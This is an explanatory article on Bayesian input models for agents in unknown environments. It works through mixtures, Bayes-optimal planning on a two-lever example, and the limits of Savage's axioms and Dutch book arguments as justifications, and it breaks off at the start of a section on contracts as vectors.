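# Bayesian Input Models: Why an Agent's Uncertainty About Its Environment Is Written as a Mixture, and Where the Justification Fails

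## What is a Bayesian input model?

A Bayesian input model describes what an agent expects to observe when it does not know which environment it is acting in. It consists of a set of candidate environments and a probability for each. The agent predicts by averaging over the candidates, and each new observation moves probability toward the candidates under which it was likely. Pedro Ortega uses the term in his Cambridge doctoral thesis, *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments* (2010).

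Bayesian input models are older than the term. Ortega calls them the standard model in adaptive control, the engineering of controllers that must learn about the system they steer. He traces Bayesian methods in control back to work by Richard Bellman in 1957 and Rudolf Kalman in 1960. In universal artificial intelligence, the theory of agents meant to cope with any computable environment, a Bayesian input model is called a Bayes mixture.

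### The interaction loop

An agent and an environment interact in cycles. In cycle $t$, the agent produces an action $a_t$ and the environment then returns an observation $o_t$. Ortega assumes finitely many possible actions and observations, and a fixed number of cycles $T$, called the horizon. The history before cycle $t$ is the string $h_{<t}=a_1o_1a_2o_2\dots a_{t-1}o_{t-1}$, which is available to both the agent and the environment.

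Conditional probabilities describe how the agent and the environment behave. The agent's policy, $\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})$, which Ortega calls the output model, gives the probability of each next action after each possible history. The environment, $Q(o_t\mid h_{<t},a_t)$, gives the probability of each observation after each history and latest action. This probability can depend on any part of the history, so the environment could be a slot machine or an opponent with a long memory. The probability of a complete history is the product of these two probabilities over all its cycles.

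The agent does not work with $Q$ but with an input model, $P(o_t\mid h_{<t},a_t)$, which gives its own probabilities for the next observation. $P$ and $Q$ have the same mathematical form, but $Q$ describes the tendencies in the world that generate the observations, while $P$ describes how plausible the agent takes each observation to be. Ortega counts an agent as knowing its environment when $P$ and $Q$ agree after every history, and adds that this rarely happens in practice.

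Purpose enters through a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to each complete history. Histories are a natural place to attach utility because the agent may see the state of the world only in part, as Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, explain. Where the observations include numerical rewards, utility can simply be their sum. A designer who maximises expected utility picks the policy that makes

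$$\sum_{h_{\le T}} U(h_{\le T})\,\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})\,P(o_t\mid h_{<t},a_t)$$

as large as possible. The formula contains $P$, not $Q$. If the two differ, the agent's expectation may lie above or below what it will get on average, and Ortega notes that little follows in general about how the two compare. This fragility is his reason for wanting an input model that learns.

### The definition

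Let $\Theta$ be a finite set whose members $\theta$ label the candidate environments. A Bayesian input model, in Ortega's definition, consists of a prior weight $P(\theta)$ for each candidate, with the weights adding up to 1, and of the probabilities $P(o_t\mid\theta,h_{<t},a_t)$ that each candidate gives to the next observation. Together they fix a joint distribution:

$$P(\theta,o_{\le t}\mid a_{\le t})=P(\theta)\prod_{\tau=1}^{t}P(o_\tau\mid\theta,h_{<\tau},a_\tau)$$

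The left side is the probability that $\theta$ is the right candidate and that the observations up to cycle $t$ are $o_1,\dots,o_t$, given the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$. The actions are to the right of the bar because the policy, not the model, assigns their probabilities. Summing the right side over all $\theta$ gives the mixture, a weighted average of the probabilities that the candidates assign to whole sequences of observations.

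Bayes' rule turns the prior weights into posterior weights one observation at a time:

$$P(\theta\mid h_{\le t})=\frac{P(o_t\mid\theta,h_{<t},a_t)\,P(\theta\mid h_{<t})}{\sum_{\theta'}P(o_t\mid\theta',h_{<t},a_t)\,P(\theta'\mid h_{<t})}$$

A candidate's new weight is its old weight times the probability it assigned to the observation, divided by the probability the whole mixture assigned to that observation. A candidate therefore gains weight exactly when it assigned the observation a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight when it assigned a lower one.

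With the current weights the agent forms its predictive distribution:

$$P(o_t\mid h_{<t},a_t)=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta\mid h_{<t})\,P(o_t\mid\theta,h_{<t},a_t)$$

The mixture is an ordinary input model for the expected-utility formula, and Ortega uses it as one. Its candidate environments need not be simple or stationary. If the true environment has positive weight, a condition called realizability, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the histories the agent experiences.

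The weights on the right do not depend on $a_t$, so choosing an action tells the agent nothing about the environment until the environment responds. In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (2026), Ortega keeps this rule and makes it central to a theory of agents. In the thesis, the rule depends on the assumption that the agent is certain of its own policy. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, treat the case where the agent is uncertain of its policy.

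Marcus Hutter's construction in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* differs from Ortega's only in its notation and in allowing countably many candidates rather than finitely many. Hutter writes $\nu$ for a candidate, $w_\nu$ for its weight and $\xi$ for the weighted sum. He interprets $w_\nu$ as the prior degree of belief that $\nu$ is the true environment. The definition has been stable since then, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still starts from a countable class, a prior over it and the policy that is optimal in the mixture.

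### Two levers

Suppose an agent can pull either of two levers, each of which pays 1 or 0. Lever 1 pays 1 with probability 3/4 in environment A and 1/4 in environment B. Lever 2 pays 1 with probability 1/2 in both. The actions are the lever pulls, the observations are the payoffs, utility is the total payoff, and the prior weights on A and B are 1/2 each.

Before any pull, the mixture gives the agent a 1/2 chance of winning on lever 1. If the agent pulls it and wins, the weight on environment A rises from 1/2 to 3/4, because A gave the win a probability of 3/4, 1.5 times the mixture's 1/2. The weight on B falls to 1/4, and the predicted chance of another win becomes 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8. If the agent had lost instead, the weight on A would have fallen to 1/4 and the predicted chance of a win to 3/8. Pulling lever 2 never changes the weights, because A and B give its outcomes the same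 probabilities.

After $k$ wins in $n$ pulls of lever 1, the weight on A is $1/(1+3^{\,n-2k})$, so it depends only on the number of wins minus the number of losses. Ortega does the same calculation for a coin with a bias of 1/4 or 3/4, though the two posterior formulas in the thesis have their labels swapped.

The figure of 5/8 can also be computed without posterior weights. Two wins in a row on lever 1 have probability 9/16 in A and 1/16 in B, so they have probability 5/16 in the mixture. Dividing by 1/2, the probability of the first win, gives 5/8. The average over sequences already includes the learning, and the recursion is a convenient way to compute it step by step.

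If the pulls were independent with a 1/2 chance of winning, the probability of two wins would be 1/4, not 5/16. Pulls are independent within A and within B. Averaging these two memoryless environments produces one with memory, in which pulls are correlated because a win is evidence for A, and A makes further wins more likely.

### Planning against the mixture

The mixture is itself an environment in the technical sense. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) proves this in one line. Its definition of an environment requires the probabilities of all possible continuations to add up to the probability of what has already happened, so that a later action cannot alter earlier observations. Every candidate meets this requirement, so any weighted average of them does too. Any method for planning in a known environment therefore works on the mixture unchanged. Ortega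 accordingly tells the designer to treat the predictive distribution as if it described a "real" environment and to solve for the best policy there.

The solution runs backward from the end. Let $F$ stand for the utility that the agent can expect from a given history onward if it acts as well as possible:

$$F(h_{\le T})=U(h_{\le T}),\qquad F(h_{<t})=\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t}P(o_t\mid h_{<t},a_t)\,F(h_{\le t})$$

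Where the environment moves, the planner averages; where the agent moves, it takes the maximum. The maximising actions make up the Bayes-optimal policy.

With two pulls on the two levers, the Bayes-optimal policy starts on lever 1 and switches to lever 2 after a loss. After a win on lever 1, pulling it again is worth 5/8, more than the 1/2 from lever 2. After a loss, pulling it again is worth 3/8, so lever 2 is better. Starting on lever 1 is therefore worth 1/2 + 1/2 × 5/8 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 17/16. Starting on lever 2 doesn't change the weights, so the second pull is worth 1/2 on either lever and the total is 1.

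The levers are equally good on the first pull alone, so the extra 1/16 comes entirely from what that pull reveals. The planner needs no curiosity bonus or rule for occasional random trials to find this gain, because it evaluates each possible future with the weights the agent would hold there. Veness and colleagues say the main subtlety in adapting their search algorithm to histories is that the prediction at a hypothetical later point must reflect the information the agent would have by then. More pulls make the information more valuable. With three, the best plan is worth 13/8 and staying on lever 2 is worth 3/2, so the gain doubles to 1/8.

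The expected payoffs of the possible plans for two pulls show where the advantage comes from.

| Plan | In A | In B | Under the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever 2 twice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lever 1 twice | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Lever 1, then lever 2 after a loss | 23/16 | 11/16 | 17/16 |
| Best plan for an agent told the environment | 3/2 | 1 | 5/4 |

Each figure in the last column is the average of the two before it. Hutter proves that, in general, the value of a fixed policy under the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the candidates. He also proves that the best value under the mixture never exceeds the average of the best values in the candidates. Here those values are 17/16 and 5/4, so an agent that was told which candidate is true would gain 3/16 on average.

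The Bayes-optimal plan is not the best plan for either environment. An agent sure it was in A would keep pulling lever 1 after a loss, and an agent sure it was in B would never pull it. So no procedure that chooses one environment and plays the best policy for it can find the Bayes-optimal plan, however it chooses.

The gap is easier to see with slightly uneven weights, such as 9/20 on A and 11/20 on B. B is now the likeliest environment, and lever 2 is better there, so an agent that acts on its best guess pulls lever 2. That pull gives no evidence about A and B, so the agent's guess never changes and it stays on lever 2. Lever 1 is also worse for the next pull alone, with a chance of 19/40, yet the Bayes-optimal agent starts on it when there are two pulls. It gives up 1/40 on the first pull and gains 1/20 on the second, for an expected total of 41/40. With two pulls, starting on lever 1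 is no longer worthwhile once the weight on A falls below 5/12. With three pulls, that threshold drops to 21/58, or about 0.36.

Some agents do commit to one candidate at a time, and Aslanides and colleagues survey two. One picks a simple candidate that still fits the data and acts optimally for it until the data rule it out. The other, Thompson sampling, draws a candidate at random according to the posterior weights and follows its best policy for a while before drawing again. In the two-lever example with even weights, an agent that uses one draw for both pulls has an expected payoff of 1. Such agents can have other merits, especially over long horizons, but they do not maximise expected utility under the mixture.

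Researchers in mainstream reinforcement learning arrived at the same construction by starting with Markov decision processes, environments in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. When the transition probabilities are unknown, they add the agent's belief about them to the state. In the two-lever example, this belief is one number, the weight on A. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the enlarged problem, called the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, and equates its optimal policy with the Bayes-optimal policy for the unknown environment.

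A Bayes-optimal agent still trades payoff for information, so *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (2023) overstates the case when it concludes that the dilemma between exploring and exploiting is a pathology of non-Bayesian methods. The prior weights determine how much payoff the agent will give up for information. With two pulls and a weight on A below 5/12, it never pulls lever 1, even if A is true. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes a related limit, which is that an agent can learn to predict the value of its own policy correctly and still be wrong about policies it never tries.

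The Bayes-optimal policy is hard to compute. For an agent with two actions, two observations and sixty cycles, Ortega counts about 4.43 × 10³⁵ elementary operations. In practice the policy serves as a standard for approximations, and Veness and colleagues devote much of their work to replacing the full search with a sampled one.

### Whose uncertainty the weights describe

Ortega describes the prior weights in two ways. When he explains the levels at which a system can be described, the designer uses them to model uncertainty on behalf of a system that does not know its environment. After the definition, they represent the agent's own ignorance, which he makes precise by assuming that the environment is drawn at random from the candidates, with probability $P(\theta)$, before the first cycle. The formulas are the same under both interpretations.

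They differ, though, in what the machine must contain. If the uncertainty is the designer's, the machine doesn't have to contain the candidates or their weights. Ortega compares the belief model to a program in a high-level language and the input model to the machine code compiled from it, and only the machine code has to run. An agent at the two levers could store only its wins minus its losses on lever 1, with nothing inside it that corresponds to "environment A", and still act exactly as the mixture prescribes.

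Meta-learning illustrates the distinction. A designer trains one neural network on many tasks drawn from some distribution, so that it adapts quickly to a new task of the same kind. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) points out that the training data then come from a Bayesian mixture, even if nobody wrote one down, and that this mixture is the best possible predictor on average. If training succeeded, a network trained half the time on A and half on B would predict another win with probability 5/8 after one win on lever 1. Training succeeds only if the network has enough memory to represent the ideal predictor and the training procedure finds it.

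Mikulik, Delétang, Ortega and colleagues tested the idea in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), using prediction tasks and bandit tasks, which are lever problems of this sort. The trained agents behaved like the Bayes-optimal ones. The two also had a similar computational structure, in that one system could approximately simulate the other. In such a case the prior weights reflect the designer's choice of training tasks, and calling them the agent's beliefs describes how it behaves. Treating the weights as the designer's is also safer in general, because it requires no claim about what happens inside the machine.

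On either reading, someone has committed to a list of environments, a single weight for each, and one rule for changing the weights. A designer could instead keep several sets of weights without choosing among them, or use no weights and look for a policy that does tolerably in the worst candidate environment. Representing uncertainty about an environment as a weighted average, rather than in one of these ways, therefore needs a justification.

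## Why would consistent preferences imply a probability over environments?

One justification starts from an agent's choices instead of its beliefs. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage laid down seven rules of consistency for ranking options and proved that any agent whose ranking obeys them chooses as if maximising expected utility under some probability. Decision theorists call this kind of result a representation theorem.

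Savage joined two older lines of work, as *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had defined a person's probabilities by the bets the person would accept, taking the value of money for granted. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had derived utilities from preferences between lotteries whose probabilities were already given. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone. Ortega bases his account of agents on this theory, using a version of the axioms by the economist David Kreps. Ortega himself translated the theory into the language of agents and environments.

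### States, consequences and acts

A state is a description of the world complete enough to determine what every option would lead to. The decision maker does not know which state is actual. A consequence is a possible result, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. An event is a set of states.

Ortega's example is a commuter who is running late and can wait for the bus or run. The states are "the bus is late" and "the bus is on time". A commuter who waits arrives fresh in both states, but is punctual only if the bus is on time. A commuter who runs arrives punctual and tired in both states, so running is a constant act.

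Savage counts every function from states to consequences as an act, whether or not anyone could perform it. With two states and three consequences there are nine acts, and the commuter can choose only two of them. The other seven include arriving fresh and on time by bus exactly when the bus is late.

The axioms need two more definitions. An agent prefers one act to another *given* an event if it would prefer the first once both were changed to agree everywhere outside that event. An event is null if, given that event, the agent is indifferent between all acts. Null events turn out to be those with probability zero.

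The examples in the table concern tickets whose payout depends on when the bus arrives. Savage's own numbers for the axioms are in brackets.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (P1) | The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive. | A commuter who prefers the bus to running, and running to cycling, prefers the bus to cycling. |
| R2 (P5) | The agent strictly prefers some consequence to some other. | The commuter would rather have £10 than nothing. |
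| R3 (P2) | Where two acts have the same consequence, it makes no difference what that consequence is. | Two tickets both pay £5 if the bus is late. The commuter's choice between them stays the same if both pay nothing in that case. |
| R4 (P3) | If the agent prefers one consequence to another, it also does so given any event that is not null. | Raising a ticket's payout from £5 to £10 if the bus is late makes it a better ticket. |
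| R5 (P4) | Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. | A commuter who would rather win £10 on "late" than on "on time" would also rather win a bicycle on "late". |
| R6 (P7) | If the agent prefers an act to each possible consequence of a second act, it likes that act at least as well as the second. The same holds in reverse, and given any event. | A ticket that the commuter prefers to a certain £5 and to a certain £10 is at least as good as a ticket that pays one or the other. |
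| R7 (P6) | If the agent prefers one act to another, it can divide the states into finitely many events so small that changing either act to a given consequence on any one of them leaves the preference intact. | The commuter prefers £10 to £5, and still would if the £10 vanished whenever a hundred coin tosses all came up heads. |

Ortega calls R6 the sure-thing principle, but almost all decision theorists now use that name for R3 alone. Savage introduced the principle with the example of a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Democrats would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Republicans would. He should therefore buy it without knowing who will win. According to *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023), Savage left this reasoning informal and used it to motivate R3, R4 and R6. Ellsberg's paradox is a pattern of choices that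 violates R3, though many people find it reasonable.

Ortega's reading of R5, that acts cannot affect probabilities, is also imprecise, because R5 is about prizes. Savage's set-up already assumes, before any axiom, that states are independent of acts.

Hartmann (2020), in *Savage's P3 is Redundant*, proved that R4 follows from the other six, which nobody had noticed in more than sixty years. Frahm and Hartmann (2023), in *Erratum to "Savage's P3 Is Redundant"*, corrected the paper's wording of R2 and R7 without changing the result. Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen (2023) showed that none of the remaining six follows from the others.

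An agent with a finite horizon has only finitely many possible histories, and Baccelli and Hartmann note that R6 matters only for acts with infinitely many possible consequences. The agent's designer can drop R4 or R6, but not both, because the other five axioms permit an agent that wants the worse of two prizes in some states.

### The representation theorem

If an agent's preferences satisfy the seven axioms, there are a probability $P$ over states and a utility function $U$ over consequences such that, for all acts $f$ and $g$, the agent likes $f$ at least as well as $g$ exactly when

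$$\int_S U(f(s))\,dP(s)\;\ge\;\int_S U(g(s))\,dP(s).$$

The probability $P$ is unique and is zero for exactly the null events. It is also nonatomic, meaning that any event with positive probability can be split into two parts that each have positive probability. The utility function $U$ is bounded and unique up to the choice of zero and unit, so the only functions of consequences that can replace it are those of the form $aU+b$ with $a$ positive. Conversely, anyone who maximises expected utility with such a $P$ and $U$ satisfies the axioms.

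The probability comes from preferences between bets. If the agent would rather win a prize on event $E$ than on event $F$, it treats $E$ as more probable, and R5 ensures that this ordering doesn't depend on the prize. To turn the ordering into numbers, Savage compares events with collections of small, almost equally likely pieces. If $E$ is more probable than 624 out of 1,000 such pieces and less probable than 626, its probability is about 5/8. R7 guarantees finer pieces whenever more precision is needed. Savage then obtains utilities from the gambles that the agent finds equally good, roughly as von Neumann and Morgenstern did.

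Savage's probabilities are only finitely additive. The probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up for any finite number of events, but need not for an infinite sequence. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, point out that countable additivity, the rule for infinite sequences, requires a further assumption, which Kenneth Arrow supplied in 1970. Using the theorem to defend a mixture over infinitely many candidates, like Hutter's, requires that assumption too.

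### From preferences to an input model

To apply the theorem to an agent, Ortega takes the states to be deterministic environments. A deterministic environment $\lambda$ specifies the one observation that would follow each history and latest action. A deterministic policy $\pi$ specifies one action for every history. Together, a policy and an environment produce exactly one full history, since each step determines the next.

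Each policy therefore induces a function $\phi_\pi$ from environments to full histories, and a function from states to consequences is what Savage means by an act. The whole correspondence, with the two levers and a single pull as the example, looks like this:

| Savage | Ortega | Two levers, one pull |
|---|---|---|
| States | Deterministic environments | Four: both levers would pay, only lever 1 would, only lever 2 would, or neither would |
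| Consequences | Full histories | Four: either lever, with a win or a loss |
| Acts | The functions that policies induce | Two: pull lever 1 or pull lever 2 |

One policy is then at least as good as another when its expected utility is at least as high:

$$\sum_{\lambda}P(\lambda)\,U(\phi_{\pi_1}(\lambda))\;\ge\;\sum_{\lambda}P(\lambda)\,U(\phi_{\pi_2}(\lambda)).$$

One clear advantage of using deterministic environments as states is that the agent's action cannot change which state it is in, as Savage's theory requires, because each environment already specifies a response to every action.

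Environments A and B each pay at random, so they are not states in this scheme. Each corresponds to a probability distribution over deterministic environments, and so does their mixture. With weights of 1/2 on A and B and one pull left, the mixture gives each of the four deterministic environments a probability of 1/4.

The input model follows by adding up probabilities. Let $\Lambda(h)$ be the set of deterministic environments that would have returned the observations in history $h$ in response to its actions. After $h_{<t}$, only the environments in $\Lambda(h_{<t})$ are still possible. The predicted probability of an observation is the share of their total probability that belongs to environments which would return it next:

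$$P(o_t\mid h_{<t},a_t)=\frac{P(\Lambda(h_{<t}a_to_t))}{P(\Lambda(h_{<t}))}.$$

Ortega's thesis leaves out the conditioning on the history. Its formula adds up the prior probabilities of all environments that would return $o_t$ at that point, including those inconsistent with the history. The two formulas agree for the first observation, or when the observations an environment would return at different points are independent under $P$. Otherwise they differ, because only the conditioned formula lets the agent learn from past observations.

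An agent gives A and B equal weight and pulls lever 1 twice. A deterministic environment must specify a payoff for each of the two possible first pulls and for each of the eight combinations of first pull, first payoff and second pull, so there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ such environments. Those that would pay on the second pull after a win on the first have a total prior probability of 1/2, so Ortega's formula predicts another win with probability 1/2, as though the agent had learned nothing from the first win. Among the environments that did pay on the first pull, their share of the probability is (5/16)/(1/2) = 5/8, which matches the mixture's prediction. The error does not affect Ortega's comparison of whole policies, which correctly sums over environments using their prior probabilities.

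### Too few environments and too few policies

Ortega's agents do not satisfy the theorem's conditions, because R7 can't hold with finitely many states. At least one state $s$ would not be null. By R4, the agent prefers a bet that pays a prize in $s$ and nothing elsewhere to a bet that never pays. But however finely anyone divides the states, one piece contains $s$, and replacing the consequence with "nothing" on that piece turns the first bet into the second. The preference then disappears, which violates R7.

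A finite horizon with finitely many actions and observations always gives finitely many deterministic environments, so the theorem never applies directly to them. Ortega acknowledges in a remark that the axioms imply an uncountably infinite set of states. He responds by assuming that $P$ and $U$ are given and asking the reader to think of them as the result of comparing acts. The set of states can be countable if Savage's assumption about which sets of states count as events is relaxed. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, relax it and outline a countably infinite model that satisfies P1 to P6, but this still does not cover the finite case.

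The more serious obstacle is that R1 requires preferences over all acts, and policies supply very few of them. With one pull, each of the four environments can be paired with any of four histories, giving $4^4=256$ acts, of which policies supply two. With two pulls, there are about $10^{1233}$ acts but only eight distinguishable policies.

An agent that will make one pull can reveal only whether it prefers lever 1, lever 2, or neither. If its utility is the payoff and it chooses lever 1, an observer can conclude that it thinks lever 1 is more likely to pay. A weight on A of 0.51 leads to that choice, and so does 0.99. If the utility is unknown, the observer can't conclude even that, because the lever is part of the history and the agent may simply like pulling lever 1.

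Perfect consistency among policies therefore does not fix the probability. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. For example, the agent might put 1/2 on "both levers would pay" and 1/2 on "neither would", instead of 1/4 on each of the four environments. Each lever would still have a 1/2 chance of paying, so the agent's input model for one pull would be the same, and every policy for one pull would do equally well under both probabilities. A justification of Bayesian agents doesn't need a unique probability over deterministic environments, but it does need a unique input model, and a weight of 0.51 on A gives a different input model than a weight of 0.99.

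The missing acts are also odd. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, represents states in general as functions from actions to consequences, much as Ortega does, and calls an act incoherent if it assigns to some state a consequence that no available action would produce there. Only 16 of the 256 acts are coherent by this test, because each environment allows two histories, one per lever. The 14 coherent acts that are not policies include "pull whichever lever will pay", which only someone who already knew the environment could carry out.

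None of the four constant acts is coherent. A constant win on lever 1, for example, would have to produce a win on lever 1 even in environments where lever 1 loses. Yet Savage's proof depends on constant acts. Gaifman and Liu describe a traveller who chooses a plane over a train and finds the flight cancelled. "Arriving by plane" is impossible in that state, but Savage's theory requires an act that leads to it in every state.

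They prove that two constant acts, one better than the other, are enough. With this weaker assumption, they assign utilities only to consequences that some act can produce, and they cover only acts with finitely many consequences. Neither restriction would be a problem for a finite agent. But policies don't include even one constant act, because different environments respond differently to the first action.

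Savage also assumes that the agent can combine any two acts, following one if an event holds and the other if it does not. A policy can do this only when earlier observations have revealed whether the event holds. For example, it can stay on lever 1 after a win and leave it after a loss, but it cannot choose the first lever according to what that lever will pay.

### Supplying the missing preferences

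A defender of the theorem can reply that preferences need not be limited to acts someone can perform. Savage held this view. When Robert Aumann objected in a 1971 letter to acts such as enjoying sunshine if it rains, Savage replied that he found the idea "fanciful" but not nonsense. Schipper reports that Savage was willing to accept such acts until something better came along.

Schipper examines two ways of avoiding incoherent acts and finds both inadequate. One is to discard every state in which some consequence is impossible. With two levers and one pull, that would discard every environment, because each rules out two of the four histories. The other is to rank only coherent acts, which leaves too few comparisons. If consequences are payoffs alone, only four of the 16 acts are coherent. Ranking these four shows little more than whether the agent thinks it more likely that only lever 1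 would pay or that only lever 2 would.

A designer can legitimately use hypothetical preferences by considering imaginary contracts, but relying on them weakens the argument. The argument was appealing because an agent's consistent actual choices seemed enough to commit it to a probability. With hypothetical preferences, that commitment depends on answers about impossible situations, and someone can decline to answer without acting inconsistently. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* that the axioms are more compelling for states that a problem naturally presents than for states that an analyst constructs. The 1,024 answer tables for two pulls of a lever are clearly constructed states.

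Hypothetical acts also leave the number of environments finite, but a randomising device can make the number of states infinite. If each state records both an environment and the point where a spinner stops, the agent can divide the states as finely as R7 requires.

However, letting the agent use the spinner to choose between levers 1 and 2 reveals nothing new. If the levers pay with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the agent pulls lever 1 with probability $q$, its expected payoff is $qp_1+(1-q)p_2$. This always lies between $p_1$ and $p_2$, so the agent ranks the random policy between always pulling lever 1 and always pulling lever 2.

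A third lever that pays with a known chance is much more useful. If we raise that chance from 0 until the agent is indifferent between lever 3 and lever 1, the chance at that point equals the agent's predicted probability of winning on lever 1. With even weights on A and B, the agent would be indifferent at 1/2 before any pull and at 5/8 after one win. The comparison must be limited to a single pull, because over a longer run lever 1 also provides useful information. Repeating the comparison after every history would recover the entire input model without any impossible acts.

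This is the most promising repair for Ortega's purpose, because it measures exactly what planning uses. It requires assuming that the agent treats the known chance as a probability and that it values a win on lever 3 exactly as much as a win on lever 1. The axioms don't guarantee the second assumption, because histories record which lever was pulled.

In *A Definition of Subjective Probability* (1963), Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann used known chances to build a full theory of subjective probability. They distinguish roulette lotteries, whose chances are known, from horse races, whose chances are not. An act assigns a roulette lottery to each outcome of the race. For example, an act might give the agent a 30% chance of a prize if the first horse wins and a 60% chance if the second wins.

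Their axioms include those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The central one, independence, requires that mixing two acts with the same third act in the same proportion doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Two further axioms require that the agent is not indifferent between all acts, and that it finds one act at least as good as another if the first act's lottery is at least as good in every state. The axioms imply a unique probability over the states, even if there are only two. MIT's *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* defines an event's probability as the known chance at which the agent is indifferent between winning a prize with that chance and winning the same prize if the event occurs.

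Anscombe and Aumann thereby remove the need for infinitely many states, but they worsen the shortage of acts. The agent must now rank every assignment of lotteries to environments, including a 30% chance of "lever 1, win" in an environment where lever 1 never pays. Their conclusion is more modest than Savage's, since they assume that the agent already uses expected utility for roulette wheels and show that it must do the same for environments. This extension is a real gain for someone who accepts that assumption. But the argument assumes part of what it would need to prove to someone who doubts that uncertainty calls for a probability at all.

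Sunehag and Hutter get their additional comparisons from payments, by requiring the agent to have preferences over every possible reward contract.

### Separating belief from utility

Even if an agent somehow had preferences over every act and satisfied every axiom, the probability would be unique only if $U$ depended on the consequence and not on the state in which it occurs. This condition, which economists call state-independent utility, is built into the form of the theorem.

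To see how much depends on it, take any other probability $Q$ that is positive wherever $P$ is. Then

$$P(s)\,U(x)=Q(s)\left[\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}\,U(x)\right].$$

The expression in square brackets is a utility that depends on the state. Paired with $Q$, it gives every act the same expected utility as $U$ does with $P$. If $Q$ gives a state a lower probability than $P$ does, the new utility makes consequences in that state count for proportionally more.

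The same exchange works for the weights on A and B. One agent could have weights of 1/2 and 1/2 and count every win as 1, while another has weights of 3/4 and 1/4 and counts a win as 2/3 in A and as 2 in B. Both value the best plan for two pulls at 17/16 and rank all other plans alike, so they always make the same choices. But their input models differ, because the first agent expects to win on lever 1 with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 5/8.

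Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, shows that neither R4 nor R5 rules out utilities that depend on the state, although Ortega reads R4 as doing so. The axioms prevent the order of the prizes from changing between states, but multiplying all the utilities in a state by a positive number does not change that order. Stricter axioms on preferences would not help, because the two descriptions imply the same preferences. An observer could attribute the same uniform probability to every agent that satisfies the axioms and explain all the differences between agents by their utilities.

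Preferences also don't determine which environments have zero probability. An agent that gives an environment no weight behaves exactly like one that gives it positive weight but does not care what happens there. We therefore can't tell from preferences alone which environments an agent considers possible, or whether realizability holds for it. Baccelli adds that preferences determine more about utilities, because these rescalings preserve the order of the consequences, and of the utility differences between them, in every state that is not null.

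If the consequences include everything the agent values, utility no longer has to depend on the state, but including more of what the agent values leaves fewer coherent acts for measuring its beliefs. Suppose winning matters more in B than in A. "A win in A" and "a win in B" then become different consequences. Since "a win in B" cannot happen in A, an act that produces it in every state is incoherent.

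Ortega's scheme assigns utility to histories, which do not specify the environment that produced them, so utility is state-independent by construction. A designer who wants an agent to maximise total payoff can stipulate this, because the designer decides what the agent is for. An observer trying to infer a finished agent's beliefs cannot, and needs evidence about the agent's utilities beyond its choices. Once utility is fixed, the agent's choices can be used to measure its probabilities. De Finetti used bets in this way, taking the value of money as given and solving for the belief.

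## Do betting arguments need weaker assumptions?

Betting arguments need weaker assumptions in one respect. An agent that bets may have as few as two possible outcomes to consider, and it doesn't have to evaluate impossible acts, such as winning on a lever that will not pay. But betting arguments take the agent's utility as given, and they require that, for every bet, the agent has a price at which it would take either side.

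### Fair prices and sure losses

Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in "Truth and Probability" (1926). De Finetti reached it independently, and in *La prévision* (1937) he identified a person's degree of belief in an event with the price they consider fair for a unit bet, which pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A price is fair if the person would be willing either to buy or to sell the bet at that price.

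Suppose an agent's fair price is 0.6 for a unit bet that the next pull of lever 1 will win, and also 0.6 for a unit bet that it will lose. A bookmaker sells the agent both bets for 1.2. Exactly one of them pays out, so the agent gets back 1 and loses 0.2 whatever the lever does. If both prices were 0.4, the bookmaker would buy both bets for 0.8 and collect 1, and the agent would again lose 0.2. The agent avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to 1.

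A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Vineberg shows in *Dutch Book Arguments* how to construct one against an agent that breaks any basic rule of probability. An agent that prices a bet below 0 would pay the bookmaker to take it, and would also have to pay out if the bet won. If the agent prices a bet that is certain to pay 1 at less than 1, the bookmaker buys it; if the price is more than 1, the bookmaker sells it to the agent. If two events exclude each other, a bet that one or the other happens must cost as much as the two separate bets together. Otherwise the bookmaker buys the cheaper side from the agent and sells the agent the more expensive side.

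In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved the converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the rules. If the prices are used as probabilities, every bet at its fair price has an expected gain of zero, and so does any finite set of such bets. A set that lost in every case would have a negative expected gain, so no such set exists.

Avoiding sure losses does not determine which probabilities an agent should have. In the two-lever example, the mixture gives prices of 1/2 and 1/2 for a win and a loss on lever 1 before any pull, and 5/8 and 3/8 after a win. Prices of 0.99 and 0.01 would avoid sure losses just as well.

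### Contracts as vectors

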